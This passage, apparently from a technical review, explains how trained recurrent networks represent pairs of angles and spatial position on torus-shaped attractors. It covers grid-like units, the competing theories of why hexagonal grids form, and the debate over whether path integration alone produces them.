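| Between units tuned to different lines | None tuned yet | No ring pattern |
| From inputs to units tuned to the first line | Ring pattern | No ring pattern |
| From inputs to units tuned to the second line | None tuned yet | Ring pattern |

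Here, a ring pattern means that units with similar preferred orientations excite each other and units with dissimilar ones inhibit each other. The recurrent connections thus support a ring for each stored line, while the matching input connections lead only to the units that represent the newest line. After the tuning changes, an input no longer pushes the memory of the first line consistently towards the new orientation, because the pushes on different units largely cancel.

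This form of protection is plausible, but the evidence is correlational. It also compares the network before and after the second line, whereas the first memory is most at risk while that line is on. During the first delay, units whose tuning matches the inputs still hold the memory, so the arrival of the second line probably triggers the memory's move. That requires a nonlinear response, as in the moving-average network, which also has to transfer an old value to a new slot. Researchers could test this explanation by presenting the second line weakly or briefly and tracking whether the first memory moves before the input distorts it.

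Perpendicular planes can also form when there is no old memory to protect from a new input. Piwek, Stokes and Summerfield (2023), in *A recurrent neural network model of prefrontal brain activity*, trained 30 networks that received two colours at the same time through separate inputs. A later cue indicated which colour to report. Before the cue, the angle between the planes for the two colours clustered around 90°. After it, the colour to be reported lay in nearly the same plane whichever input it came from, at an average angle of about 6°, so one readout could work for both inputs.

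### When a torus is unavoidable

If a network stores two angles in sequence and recalls them accurately, its states at any one moment in the delay must form a torus, as Pellegrino and Chadwick (2025) proved in *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations*. If two different pairs of angles led to the same state at the same moment, the network would receive identical inputs from then on, so it would produce identical outputs and get at least one pair wrong. Each pair must therefore have its own state, and because the state changes smoothly with the angles, these states form a torus. With three angles, they form a three-dimensional torus.

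The proof doesn't require the states to be at rest or to attract nearby states. The torus could move through state space during the delay, as long as it never passed through itself. Finding a torus in the activity of an accurate network is therefore not evidence that the network has a torus attractor.

The theorem also does not determine the geometry. In a 100-unit network, Pellegrino and Chadwick found a torus that was stable over the delay but had areas of positive and negative curvature, whereas a flat torus has zero curvature everywhere. During recall, the torus shrank along the angle that the network was not going to report next. The network had only two outputs, which reported each angle in turn, so it had to align one angle at a time with the same readout. This may partly explain why its torus was less flat than that of Cueva and colleagues.

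The same reasoning covers only part of the double integration task. The network's initial state depends on the two starting angles, so if both turning speeds stay at zero, an accurate network must keep a different state for each pair of angles. When the speeds are not zero, different input sequences could lead to the same two angles but leave the network in different states, so one pair could have several states. To check for a single torus, researchers could give a network many input sequences that end at the same angles, remove the input and measure how far apart the final states are.

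A torus is the expected surface for both tasks, but nobody has shown that the dynamics on it are the same. Ságodi and colleagues counted fixed points but did not report the tuning of units. Cueva and colleagues did study tuning, along with planes, but they did not measure drift.

### Separate rings or one mixed population

A network could store the two angles in separate groups of units, each with its own ring, or in one population whose units all respond to both. Either arrangement can produce exactly the same torus. For example, four units could carry cos θ, sin θ, cos φ and sin φ. Four other units could carry

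(cos θ + cos φ)/√2, (cos θ − cos φ)/√2, (sin θ + sin φ)/√2, (sin θ − sin φ)/√2

The second set is a rotation of the first, so the distances between states are the same in both. Betti numbers, the participation ratio and the angles between planes therefore can't be used to distinguish the two sets.

To tell them apart, one has to examine individual units. Record each unit's activity for a grid of angle pairs, then average over φ to get its response a(θ) and over θ to get b(φ). The unit's preference for θ is

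s = Var(a) / [Var(a) + Var(b)]

For every unit, s is 0 or 1 with separate rings and ½ in the mixed example. Silencing the units with the highest s would test whether the network can lose θ without damaging φ.

This score fails for a unit that responds only to the difference between the angles, because both averages are flat. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) offers a more general measure. It calculates how much a unit's activity reveals about each variable when the other is known, then scores how far the unit specialises in one of them.

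The theory also predicts when separate units should form for the two angles, in networks whose activity can't be negative and whose training penalises large activities and weights. A mixed unit with activity cos θ + cos φ + c needs c = 2 to avoid negative values, because both cosines can be at their lowest at the same time. Its average squared activity is then 5, while two separate units, cos θ + 1 and cos φ + 1, have a total of 3. If the training examples left out the pairs of angles where both cosines are low, a mixed unit could need a smaller constant and might have the lower penalty.

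At any one moment, most units in Cueva and colleagues' network responded to only one line, which fits this prediction. The units couldn't have negative activity, but the loss didn't penalise large activities. The researchers also found nearly perpendicular planes in networks with tanh units, which can have negative activity. Scoring those units individually would show whether they also specialise in one line or whether the planes stay perpendicular when units respond to both.

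The scores have to be computed separately for each delay. If a unit represents the first line in one delay and the second line in the next, averaging over the trial would make it look mixed, even though the network keeps two separate rings throughout the second delay.

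## Networks that track position: a flat space stored on a torus

Several networks trained to track position have developed grid-like units, whose activity peaks at regularly repeating places across a room. As the agent crosses the room, a group of these units with the same spacing repeatedly goes through the same states, and those states form a torus. A position in a room takes two coordinates, like a pair of angles, but a room is flat and has edges, so by the reasoning in the first section, the states would be expected to form a flat sheet instead.

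### Why a repeating pattern gives a torus

Suppose all the units in a group share the same spacing and orientation and differ only in where their peaks lie. When the agent moves one spacing along either of two grid axes, every unit returns to its earlier activity. The room therefore splits into identical tiles, and the group's state depends only on the agent's position within a tile. An agent that leaves a tile through one edge enters the next tile through the opposite edge, and the group's state is the same as if the agent had re-entered the old tile there. Joining opposite edges makes a torus, as it did with the square of angle pairs in the previous section.

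For a hexagonal grid, the tile is a diamond, and an ideal unit's activity is a sum of three waves:

r_i(x) = Σ_a cos(k_a · x − φ_ia)

Here x is the position, the three vectors k_a have the same length and point at 0°, 60° and 120°, and the phases φ_ia determine where unit i has its peaks. The group's state depends on x only through six numbers, the cosines and sines of the three products k_a · x. The vector at 60° is the sum of the other two, so two of these products determine the third, and the surface is still two-dimensional. Its embedding dimension is 6, compared with 4 for a torus made of two circles.

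The group's state gives the position within a tile but doesn't identify the tile. In a square arena 2.2 metres wide, a grid with a spacing of 50 cm has about 22 tiles, so each state corresponds to about 22 positions.

### Two periods identify more positions than one

Groups with different spacings can remove this ambiguity. Take 12 positions along a track and two rings of units, one that repeats every 3 positions and one that repeats every 4:

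| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase with period 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Phase with period 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

With two rings of periods 3 and 4, each phase repeats, but the pair of phases does not repeat until position 12, where both return to 0. With one unit per phase, 7 units identify 12 positions. Adding a third ring with period 5 raises this to 60 positions with 12 units. If no two periods share a factor greater than 1, the number of positions is the product of the periods, while the number of units is only their sum.

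Path integration is simple with this code because a step to the right advances every phase by one, so each ring can update independently. But a small error in one phase can cause a large error in position. If the phase with period 3 slips from 0 to 1 at position 0, the pair becomes (1, 0), which stands for position 4. If the other phase slips instead, the pair becomes (0, 1), which stands for position 9.

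The attractor can also have more dimensions than the position. Position on a track has only one coordinate, but two independent ring attractors together make a two-dimensional torus. On a continuous track of length 12, the positions trace a single curve on this torus that winds four times round one ring and three times round the other. In a room, three independent groups with different spacings would have a six-dimensional attractor, and the positions would cover only a two-dimensional sheet within it.

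### Training on coordinates

*Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks* (Cueva and Wei, 2018) reported the first grid-like units in a network trained to navigate. The network has 100 tanh units. It receives the agent's speed and direction, and its two linear outputs are trained to match the agent's x and y coordinates over 500 time steps. The agent wanders around a square, triangular or hexagonal arena and turns away from the walls.

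After training, some units were most active at points on a regular lattice, which was roughly rectangular in the square arena and closer to triangular in the other two. Others responded along a wall (border units), in parallel bands or in irregular patches. The border units appeared early in training, and the grid-like units resembled them at first before developing lattices. These lattices repeated only a few times across the arena and did not come in a range of spacings.

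Grid-like units appeared only when the loss penalised high activity and the network had to store its position despite noise. To impose the second condition, Cueva and Wei added noise to the units and set the agent's speed to zero for much of the time, for example 90 per cent. Training with a mostly stationary agent encourages the network to form resting states.

The errors are also consistent with a continuous attractor. Away from the walls, the squared position error grew roughly in proportion to time, as it does when noise moves a state along such an attractor. The network used encounters with walls to reduce the error, which stayed stable in runs at least 10,000 times longer than those in training. But the squared error grows this way in any integrator whose mistakes are independent, and Cueva and Wei did not search for slow points. The network's connections did not seem to resemble those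 of standard attractor models, and Cueva and Wei left the mechanism as an open question.

A linear readout can give the right coordinates only if different positions have different network states. The state of the whole network therefore can't repeat across the arena, even though the activity of some units does. If the network has a torus, the torus involves only part of the network's activity.

### Training on place cells

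A place cell is a neuron that fires when an animal is in one particular part of a room. In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018) trained an LSTM with 128 units to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells and head-direction cells, given the agent's forward speed and turning speed. The LSTM feeds a layer of 512 linear units, which feed the outputs. During training, dropout silences a random half of the linear units at every step.

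In a square arena 2.2 metres wide, the trained network's position error averaged 16 cm after 15 seconds, compared with 91 cm for an untrained network. Of its 512 linear units, 129 were grid-like, and their spacings clustered around 47, 70 and 106 cm. In 100 retrained networks, an average of 23 per cent of the linear units were grid-like. No grid-like units appeared without dropout or similar regularisation.

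Three spacings could work together like the periods of 3 and 4. Along a direction where all three grids line up, the two finer grids both repeat after about 140 cm, but the coarsest is then a third of the way through a cycle. All three nearly repeat together only after about 420 cm (9 × 47, 6 × 70 and 4 × 106), which is longer than the arena's 311 cm diagonal.

However, the grid-like units are in a linear layer outside the recurrent part of the network. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the LSTM's output and has no connections to the others, so the layer can't store anything from one step to the next. If there is a torus attractor, it has to be in the LSTM. Banino and colleagues studied the tuning of the linear units, not the LSTM's resting states.

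Banino and colleagues also fed the linear layer's activity to a second network that steered an agent towards a goal. In principle, comparing the phases at the agent's position with those at the goal gives the direction and distance to the goal. When they replaced the goal's activity pattern with one from another place, the agent went there instead. The patterns therefore contain usable information about position, but this result doesn't show that the network can hold a pattern, because the steering network received the goal's pattern as an input throughout the journey.

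Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, found two problems with Banino's network. Its most grid-like units scored no higher on a measure of sixfold symmetry than random maps of smoothed noise. And when the agent walked past where a wall had been removed, the units' activity usually froze at its boundary values. A torus has no edge, so a network that moves its state around one should keep repeating its pattern beyond the wall. The freezing suggests that the network instead stores position on a sheet that ends at the walls, where the pattern can't continue.

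### How training selects hexagons

Sorscher and most of the same co-authors had already explained the different grid patterns in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019) by analysing the step from hidden units to place-cell outputs. They extended the theory in 2023.

Divide the arena into small bins. Let the vector g hold one hidden unit's activity in every bin, and let the matrix P hold the target activity of n place cells in every bin. If the readout weights are always the best ones for g, the unit that reproduces the targets most accurately is the one that maximises

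gᵀΣg, where Σ = PPᵀ/n and gᵀg = 1

Each entry of Σ measures how similar the targets are at two places. Gradient ascent changes the unit's activity map according to

dg/dt = −λg + Σg

where t is training time and λ keeps the total activity fixed. Places with similar targets push each other's activity in the same direction, and places with opposite targets push it in opposite directions. A regular pattern then grows from random beginnings.

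If the place cells cover the arena evenly, the similarity of two places depends only on the displacement between them. The best patterns are then plane waves, apart from effects at the walls, and each wave's score is the power of a single place cell's target at that wave's frequency. Sorscher and colleagues mostly used centre-surround targets, which are positive near the cell's preferred place and negative in a band around it. Such a target has its greatest power at a particular wavelength. For example, take a Gaussian of width s and subtract one of width 2s with the same total. The power at spatial frequency k is proportional to

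(e^(−s²k²/2) − e^(−2s²k²))²

which is greatest at k = 0.96/s, or a wavelength of 6.5s. With s = 10 cm, the best waves have crests 65 cm apart.

The target is round, so a wave's direction doesn't affect its score. If we plot each wave's horizontal frequency against its vertical frequency, the best waves form a ring around the origin. Any mixture of these waves reproduces the targets equally well, whether they form stripes, squares or irregular patches.

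The walls allow only certain frequencies. Wide targets make the ring small, so it passes close to only a few waves, mainly horizontal and vertical ones, which combine into square grids like those of Cueva and Wei. Narrow targets make the ring large, so it passes close to many waves, which combine into irregular patterns like those of Banino and colleagues.

Requiring the units' activity to be non-negative breaks the tie. Here are three patterns, scaled to have the same variance:

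| Pattern | Highest value | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|
| One wave (stripes) | 1.41 | −1.41 |
| Two perpendicular waves (square grid) | 2.00 | −2.00 |
| Three waves 60° apart (hexagonal grid) | 2.45 | −1.22 |

The hexagonal grid has the shallowest troughs, so it fits the requirement best. To show this in general, Sorscher and colleagues add a penalty for negative activity and expand it in powers of g. The cubic term favours sets of three waves whose frequency vectors sum to zero. Vectors on the ring all have the same length, so three of them can sum to zero only if they form an equilateral triangle. The corresponding waves have crests at 60° to each other and make a hexagonal grid.

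Their simulations agreed with the theory in a one-layer network, an LSTM like Banino's and a plain recurrent network. All three formed square grids when the targets were wide and had no surround, irregular patterns when the targets were centre-surround, and hexagonal grids when the network also had a non-negativity constraint.

Neither the theory nor the one-layer network includes velocity or memory, so hexagonal tuning is not evidence of an attractor. The theory also depends on the form of the targets, which researchers dispute. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023) found evidence from recorded place cells against two of the theory's assumptions. Hexagonal grids can also arise in other ways, for example when equal steps in the room have to produce equal steps in the network's state, as in *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training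 Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023).

### Slow points on a torus

Sorscher and colleagues tested the dynamics separately, in a recurrent network of 4,096 units:

r_(t+1) = [J r_t + M v_t]₊

Here r is the activity, v is the agent's velocity, J and M are trained weights, and [ ]₊ replaces negative numbers with zero. The network had to produce the activities of 512 place cells over paths of 20 steps. A small penalty on the recurrent weights helped it keep tracking position well beyond the walls of the training arena.

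The researchers set the velocity to zero and searched for slow points by minimising q, starting from the network's states at 100 × 100 places in the arena. They worked out each unit's three wave phases and used them to define three pairs of axes. The slow points formed a ring when projected onto each pair. Together, the rings make up the six-dimensional torus described above, and the state went around the torus several times as the agent crossed the arena. The same analysis of smoothed noise gave no rings, so the method itself is unlikely to create them.

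The six dimensions that contain the torus hold only 52 per cent of the variance in the network's activity. In the full space, moving the agent by one spacing brought the state close to where it had started, but not exactly there. The state came much closer when the researchers included only the most grid-like units.

Persistent homology gave the Betti numbers of a torus. The researchers calculated these from each unit's average activity at each place as the agent moved, after reducing the data to seven dimensions, so the result describes only the shape of the activity. The slow points are better evidence for an attractor.

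We can't infer from their positions how fast the state drifts between them, and training covered only 20 steps. Measuring the drift over a long free run, as Ságodi and colleagues did for two angles, would show whether this torus is close to a continuum or has a few widely separated stable points.

### Moving around the torus

As on a ring, a velocity input has to push the state in a direction that changes from place to place. To a first approximation, the push that unit i receives is

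Δ_i = Σ_j J_ij s_j (M_jx v_x + M_jy v_y)

where s_j is 1 if unit j is active and 0 if it is silent. Each unit's velocity input depends only on the velocity, but only the active units pass it on. Different units are active in different parts of the torus, so the same velocity gives a different push in each part.

To see the pattern of this push, Sorscher and colleagues arranged the units on a flat sheet, placing units with similar phases close together. At any moment, the activity formed a hexagonal pattern of bumps on the sheet. The push added activity on the leading side of each bump and removed it on the trailing side, much as the shifters do in the ring networks.

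Hand-built torus models use four groups of shifter units, each with connections offset in a different direction. The trained network had no such distinct groups. Its offsets varied randomly around zero, and the connections of a single unit showed no clear pattern. The push appeared only in the sum over all units. Similarly, the network had the local excitation and longer-range inhibition of a hand-built model only on average.

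The push was at about the same angle to the correct direction everywhere, although it did not point exactly along the torus. This is accurate enough for path integration because the part of the push that points off the torus decays, and the rest moves the state by a consistent amount for each step the agent takes.

Silencing the most grid-like units badly impaired position tracking, while silencing the least grid-like ones had little effect. The less regular units helped with the output. Adding more of them kept improving a readout of the place-cell activities, whereas adding perfect grid units soon stopped helping.

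### A sheet rolled up into a torus

These results suggest how a torus can store position in a flat room. The network must produce different place-cell activity at different positions, so its states can't repeat exactly from tile to tile. Sorscher and colleagues found slow points that matched positions throughout the arena and produced distinguishable outputs. Strictly speaking, the slow surface is therefore a sheet, rolled up so that it looks like a torus in the six dimensions of the grid pattern.

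A coil is the equivalent in one dimension:

(cos x, sin x, 0.3x/2π)

From one end the coil looks like a circle, but each turn is 0.3 above the last, so different values of x map to different points and the coil is topologically a line. Persistent homology would still find a long-lived loop because, with dense sampling, neighbouring turns join at a distance of about 0.3 and the middle doesn't fill in until about 1.7. A tightly rolled sheet could therefore produce a barcode with the Betti numbers of a torus.

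The two parts of the memory may not be equally stable. The grid-like activity gives the position within a tile, and the less regular activity has to distinguish the tiles. If the less regular activity faded faster during a free run, the network would still encode the position within a tile but no longer encode which tile. Researchers could check this by decoding both the tile and the position within it at different times in the same run.

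### Networks that only predict what comes next

The networks above were all trained to output position or the activity of place cells based on it. Levenstein and co-authors instead trained recurrent networks to predict what an agent would see. As Levenstein explains in the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Replaying the past, predicting the future* (2025), the agent moves through a world of coloured floor tiles and walls and sees the 7 × 7 tiles in front of it. An early version of the network learned to predict the next view and developed place-like units, but it didn't produce "replay", activity that follows a path through the room without sensory input.

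In *Sequential predictive learning is a unifying theory for hippocampal representation and replay* (2024), every form of predictive learning produced place-tuned units, but replay appeared only in networks that had recurrent connections, received the agent's head direction and predicted several steps ahead. These conditions favoured a continuous attractor that reflected the geometry of the room. In *Hippocampal theta sweeps are a data-efficient algorithm for cognitive map formation* (2025), Levenstein, Efremov and colleagues also found that predicting sequences, unlike simple next-step prediction, produced a continuous surface of states that was critical for replay.

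The overlap between views may explain the difference. When the agent moves forward by one tile, 42 of the 49 tiles in the next view are already in the current one, so the network can predict most of the next view without tracking the agent's position. After seven steps forward, none of the old tiles are in view. To predict what the agent will see then, the network needs a memory of the room and has to keep track of the agent's position in it.

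In these networks, a map-like surface can form without position labels and persist without sensory input. During replay, the activity followed paths with statistics like those of waking movement, and an artificial head-direction signal could steer it. This movement could come from noise pushing the state along a continuous attractor or from the network's own dynamics. Measuring the state's speed without noise or head-direction signals would distinguish between these explanations.

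A surface that reflects the geometry of an open room should be a sheet without loops. If it is, these networks match the shape of the position variable more directly than networks with grid-like units do.

Prediction can also produce grid-like units. In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026) trained a network of 2,048 units to predict an agent's next observation from its movement and a noisy, partly masked observation. Half the units receive these inputs directly. Each unit only excites or only inhibits others. The network is not trained to output position, but the observations contain information about the room's geometry because the researchers designed them to be similar at nearby places.

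The main network had 307 place-like and 58 grid-like units. Across ten networks with different random seeds, the number of place-like units averaged about 299 with a standard deviation of 5, while the number of grid-like units averaged 30 with a standard deviation of 19. The grid-like units also depended more on the network's design. When Wang and colleagues allowed each unit to both excite and inhibit others, there were only 3 grid-like units among those without direct input. When they let the network learn a constant input to each unit, there were no grid-like units, but place-like units still formed.

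The grid-like units had a single typical spacing of about 26 cm in an arena 2.2 metres wide, so their pattern divided the arena into about 85 repeating tiles. Their activity alone would match one position in each tile, but the place-like units in the same network could identify the right one.

In a maze of parallel corridors, the grid maps broke up into separate pieces, one for each corridor. The underlying torus could still be intact, with the state moving around the same torus in every corridor but starting from a different point in each. Two units whose peaks lie 10 cm apart in one corridor would then keep the same offset in the others, even though both maps had shifted.

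Wang and colleagues suggest that the place-like units correct faulty observations by pulling them towards valid ones, while the grid-like units update the position. They infer this from the units' tuning rather than from measurements of the network's resting states. Without observations or movement signals, the grid-like activity might persist on a torus, or the network might settle into states that represent a few places in the room.

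## Does the torus come from the task or from the training set-up?

The network with the clearest evidence of a torus learned to reproduce place-cell activity of a particular shape, so the torus could come from the task of tracking position or from the choice of target. In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) trained more than 11,000 networks with different targets and settings. Most learned to track position, but few developed grid-like units.

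### Eleven thousand networks

Every network received an agent's starting position and velocity in a square arena 2.2 metres wide, and had to output the agent's position. Schaeffer and colleagues varied the architecture (plain networks, LSTMs, GRUs and UGRNNs), activation function, optimiser, regularisation, random seed and form of the output. A network passed the tracking test if its position error was below 10 cm.

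Schaeffer and colleagues measured grid-like tuning with a grid score, which is high if a unit's activity map matches itself after a 60° rotation but not after a 30° one. They counted a network as possibly grid-like if at least one unit scored above 0.8, even though some high-scoring units had no repeating pattern. Even with this lenient standard, they found possible grid-like units in fewer than 10 per cent of the networks that tracked position well.

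That percentage depends on which settings went into the sweep, so it isn't a general probability of getting grid cells. The researchers concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before, which should have raised it. The breakdown by target is more informative:

| What the network had to output | Grid-like units |
|---|---|
| Cartesian or polar coordinates | None |
| Place cells with Gaussian bumps | No more than in smoothed noise |
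| Place cells with a centre and a surround of equal height | None |
| Place cells with a centre and a surround of adjusted heights | Very rare |
| Place cells defined by a difference of softmaxes | Yes, at some widths |
| The same, with mixed widths and several bumps per cell | None |

Cueva and Wei got lattices from Cartesian coordinates, but only with noise, an activity penalty and a mostly stationary agent. The sweep's main settings included none of these, so the first row shows only that coordinates aren't enough by themselves.

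### Why the surround has to be just right

A difference of softmaxes is a narrow bump minus a wide one. The bumps are normalised so that, at each position, the narrow bumps of all the place cells sum to 1 and the wide ones also sum to 1. The total activity of the place cells is therefore zero everywhere.

The theory from the previous section explains why this matters. It predicts that hidden units will adopt whichever pattern has the most power in the targets, and a uniform pattern, with the same activity everywhere, competes with the waves. Take a centre of width s and a surround of width 2s. In two dimensions, the power at spatial frequency k is proportional to

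(e^(−s²k²/2) − 4h e^(−2s²k²))²

where h is the height of the surround relative to the centre. This gives:

| Height of the surround (h) | Power of the uniform pattern | Power of the best wave |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain Gaussian) | 1 | No peak |
| 1 (equal heights) | 9 | 0.09 |
| 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| 0.25 (the two parts cancel) | 0 | 0.22 |

If the centre and surround have equal heights, the uniform pattern has about 100 times the power of the best wave, so no lattice should form. The difference of softmaxes corresponds to the last row, at least away from the walls. Schaeffer and colleagues found that papers on grid-like networks described a surround of equal height while their code used softmaxes, so someone who followed the written description would have got no grids.

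Having the right spectrum wasn't enough in practice. Schaeffer and colleagues densely searched the surrounds that the theory allows, and only one of 1,086 runs did better than the softmax networks. Its surround had a relative height of 0.28, and two more runs with the same settings but different random seeds failed.

The softmax networks were also sensitive to the width of the targets. Grid-like units appeared much less often at 11 or 13 cm than at 12 cm. The width determined the grid spacing too, and almost every network had only one spacing. Rodents have several groups of grid cells, and the spacing increases by a factor of about 1.4 from one group to the next. The trained networks can't predict that ratio, because the experimenter sets the spacing by choosing the width.

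Real place cells are less uniform than any of these targets. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore gave each target cell one or several bumps and drew their widths from a range of 6 cm to 1 metre. The networks tracked position as accurately as before, but the grid-like units disappeared.

### The reply

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that these results agree with their theory. They argue that hexagonal grids appear robustly under the conditions where the theory predicts them and not elsewhere, so a sweep that includes many settings outside those conditions will contain many networks without grids.

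Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, replied that this concedes their main point. If the power spectrum of the targets decides whether grids form, then learning to track position doesn't produce them by itself. They also disputed how well the theory predicts the results of training:

- **Target width.** Sorscher and colleagues had reported that softmax targets work reliably from 11 to 13 cm. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated their own sweep with 4,096 units instead of 1,024, to match the other group's networks, and again found that small changes in width removed the grids.
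- **Gaussian targets.** Sorscher and colleagues had released code that produced square lattices from Gaussian targets. Schaeffer and colleagues found that these lattices needed a high rate of dropout, which didn't improve position tracking, and appeared only in a layer outside the recurrent network.
- **Non-negative activity.** The theory predicts that this constraint favours hexagons over squares. In the new experiments, it raised the scores for hexagonal patterns but raised those for square patterns even more.

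Both sides accept that a network can track position accurately without grid-like units and that the shape of the targets has a decisive effect. They disagree about whether the theory's conditions are sufficient and whether it is fair to say grids "emerge" from path integration. I think Schaeffer and colleagues are right about the wording, but Sorscher and colleagues' theory explains which targets produce grids and does not require every accurate network to have them.

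The gap between theory and training is not surprising, because the theory assumes that each hidden unit's activity is a fixed function of position from the start. In a recurrent network, this is true only after the network has learned to keep track of position. Before that, the same place can produce different activity depending on the path taken to it.

*Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* disputes, on biological grounds, the assumptions that the targets, as a population, look the same from every position and that each target has a carefully tuned centre and surround. Later versions of the theory suggest that the targets might represent some other quantity in the brain.

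In a comment published with *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, a review of grid-cell theory, a referee describes a more general risk in using the same trained network to study both what grid cells are for and what the biological constraints are. Researchers can adjust the constraints until the expected cells appear. According to the referee, a trained network can test what grid cells are for if the constraints are already known, or help identify the constraints if the function is known.

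### What the sweep means for the attractor

Grid scores measure the tuning of single units, not the network's resting states. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't search for slow points, so the networks without grid-like units may still have continuous attractors, such as a sheet of slow points, one for each position.

The results weaken the link between the task and the torus. Tracking position in a room requires a two-dimensional memory, but the task does not require that memory to repeat every 50 or 100 cm. In these networks, the repetition came from targets with a built-in wavelength. The torus that Sorscher and colleagues found in the trained network's slow points is a real property of its dynamics, and training did not specify it directly, but it depends on this choice of target.

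### Demanding a good code instead

Another approach is to drop the place-cell targets and train the network directly for the properties that make a grid code useful. Schaeffer and colleagues suggested several in 2022, including non-negative activity, a capacity that grows exponentially with the number of cells, and the ability to correct errors. The loss is self-supervised, meaning it compares the network's states with each other rather than with target outputs supplied by the researcher.

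Adding rings to the track from the previous section makes error correction possible. With two rings of periods 3 and 4, a slip of one phase at position 0 produced the code for position 4, so the error could not be detected. Suppose we add rings with periods 5 and 7 but keep only the 12 original positions. Any two positions now share at most one phase, because sharing two would require the distance between them to be a multiple of both rings' periods, which is at least 12 and longer than the track. If one phase slips, the correct position still matches three of the four phases, while every other position matches at most two, so a decoder can find the right answer.

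This takes 19 units instead of 7. The extra units leave most combinations of phases unused, so the combinations that represent positions are farther apart. A network that has to keep its states far apart, update them from velocity and use limited space is therefore under pressure to combine several periods.

Schaeffer and colleagues report that a network trained both to track position and to pack its states efficiently formed grid cells with several different spacings, without any supervised targets, whereas the softmax networks had only one spacing. A torus was neither a target nor a built-in constraint, so any torus in the network's states would result from these demands. But the researchers chose the demands because earlier theory had identified them as strengths of the grid code. The experiment therefore shows that these demands can produce grid cells, but not that navigation alone is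 enough to produce them.

### Equal steps in the room and in the network

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Isometry of Lie Group Representation in Recurrent Network of Grid Cells*, imposed a geometric demand. Let v(x) be the network's state when the agent is at position x. A short step δx should change the state by

‖v(x + δx) − v(x)‖ = s‖δx‖

up to terms that are negligible for short steps. The number s sets the scale. This condition, called conformal isometry, means that a one-centimetre step moves the state the same distance whether the agent goes north, east or in any direction between. If s is also the same everywhere, the network's map of the room is like a sheet of paper that someone has bent or rolled up without stretching it.

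To impose the condition, Xu and colleagues added a term to the loss. It takes two steps of equal length from the same place in different directions, calculates how far each moves the state, and penalises the difference:

L = E[(‖v(x + Δx₁) − v(x)‖²/‖Δx₁‖² − ‖v(x + Δx₂) − v(x)‖²/‖Δx₂‖²)²]

The networks kept a place-cell output but were trained on plain Gaussian targets, which have no preferred wavelength. The 1,800 units were divided in advance into 150 groups of 12, with recurrent connections only inside each group. Hexagonal patterns appeared in a network of rectified units and in an LSTM. Without the extra term, the Gaussian targets produced no lattices.

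### Why equal steps favour hexagons

Suppose the units' activity consists of waves with the same wavelength, and let k_a be their frequency vectors. If the units cover all phases evenly, a step Δx changes the state by a squared distance of

c Σ_a 4 sin²(k_a · Δx/2)

where c is a constant. For very short steps, this is approximately c Σ_a (k_a · Δx)². A single wave fails the test, because a step along its crests changes nothing. Two perpendicular waves pass, by Pythagoras's theorem, and so do three waves at 60° to each other. The condition for infinitely short steps therefore rules out stripes but doesn't choose between squares and hexagons.

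The difference appears with longer steps. Here are the distances that the state moves when the agent takes a step of a quarter of a wavelength, scaled so that very short steps count equally in the square and hexagonal patterns:

| Pattern | Direction with the largest change | Direction with the smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| One wave (stripes) | 1.41 | 0 |
| Two perpendicular waves (square grid) | 1.49 | 1.41 |
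| Three waves 60° apart (hexagonal grid) | 1.454 | 1.452 |

On the square grid, a diagonal step moves the state about 5 per cent further than a step of the same length along an axis, while on the hexagonal grid the difference is about 0.1 per cent. This is because the next term in the expansion of the formula depends on the sum of the fourth powers of k_a · Δx. For two perpendicular waves, that sum is half as large along the diagonal as along an axis, but for three waves it is the same in every direction.

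Training compares steps of finite length, so it should favor hexagons as long as the steps aren't too short. This argument is about ideal waves and doesn't prove that trained networks behave the same way. In 2022, Xu and colleagues wrote that they could not yet prove why hexagons are favored.

### Where the torus comes from in this model

Xu and colleagues also give a reason to expect a torus. They require the network's updates to combine like movements in a plane. Taking steps Δx₁ and Δx₂ in either order must have the same effect as taking one step Δx₁ + Δx₂, and a step of zero must leave the state unchanged. They argue that the states form a compact surface because neural activity is bounded. A theorem about groups of continuous transformations then implies that the surface is a torus.

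The argument has a gap, because a compact surface has to be closed as well as bounded, meaning that it contains all the points its states come arbitrarily close to. Take a position x on an endless track and the state

(cos x, sin x, cos √2x, sin √2x)

Its activity is bounded, equal steps always move it equal distances, and movements combine correctly. But because the two periods have no common multiple, the state winds around a torus without ever repeating, and the positions still form a line. The state of a group of units with a single spacing does repeat, which is the case the theorem describes. A finite room is a third case, because training never tests what happens after an unlimited number of steps.

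Suppose the network updates as v → [Wv + UΔx]₊. Because a zero step must change nothing, every v(x) is a fixed point when Δx is zero. Moving to a neighbouring fixed point changes the state by a small displacement, which the network must also leave unchanged. The Jacobian therefore has an eigenvalue of 1 in both directions along the surface, as a continuous attractor in discrete time requires. Equal steps make the two directions perpendicular and equally sensitive to velocity. The surface attracts nearby states only if the other eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in magnitude, which the equations don't guarantee.

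The follow-up, *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization*, builds equal steps into the architecture. If F is the update and f(v, θ) is the rate at which a movement in direction θ changes the state, the network replaces the agent's step length Δr with

sΔr / ‖f(v, θ)‖

If the state is too sensitive to movement in some direction, the division reduces the step by exactly the right amount, so the network does not have to learn equal steps. The loss for the non-linear networks also includes a term for zero movement, which pushes v(x) to be a fixed point at every position.

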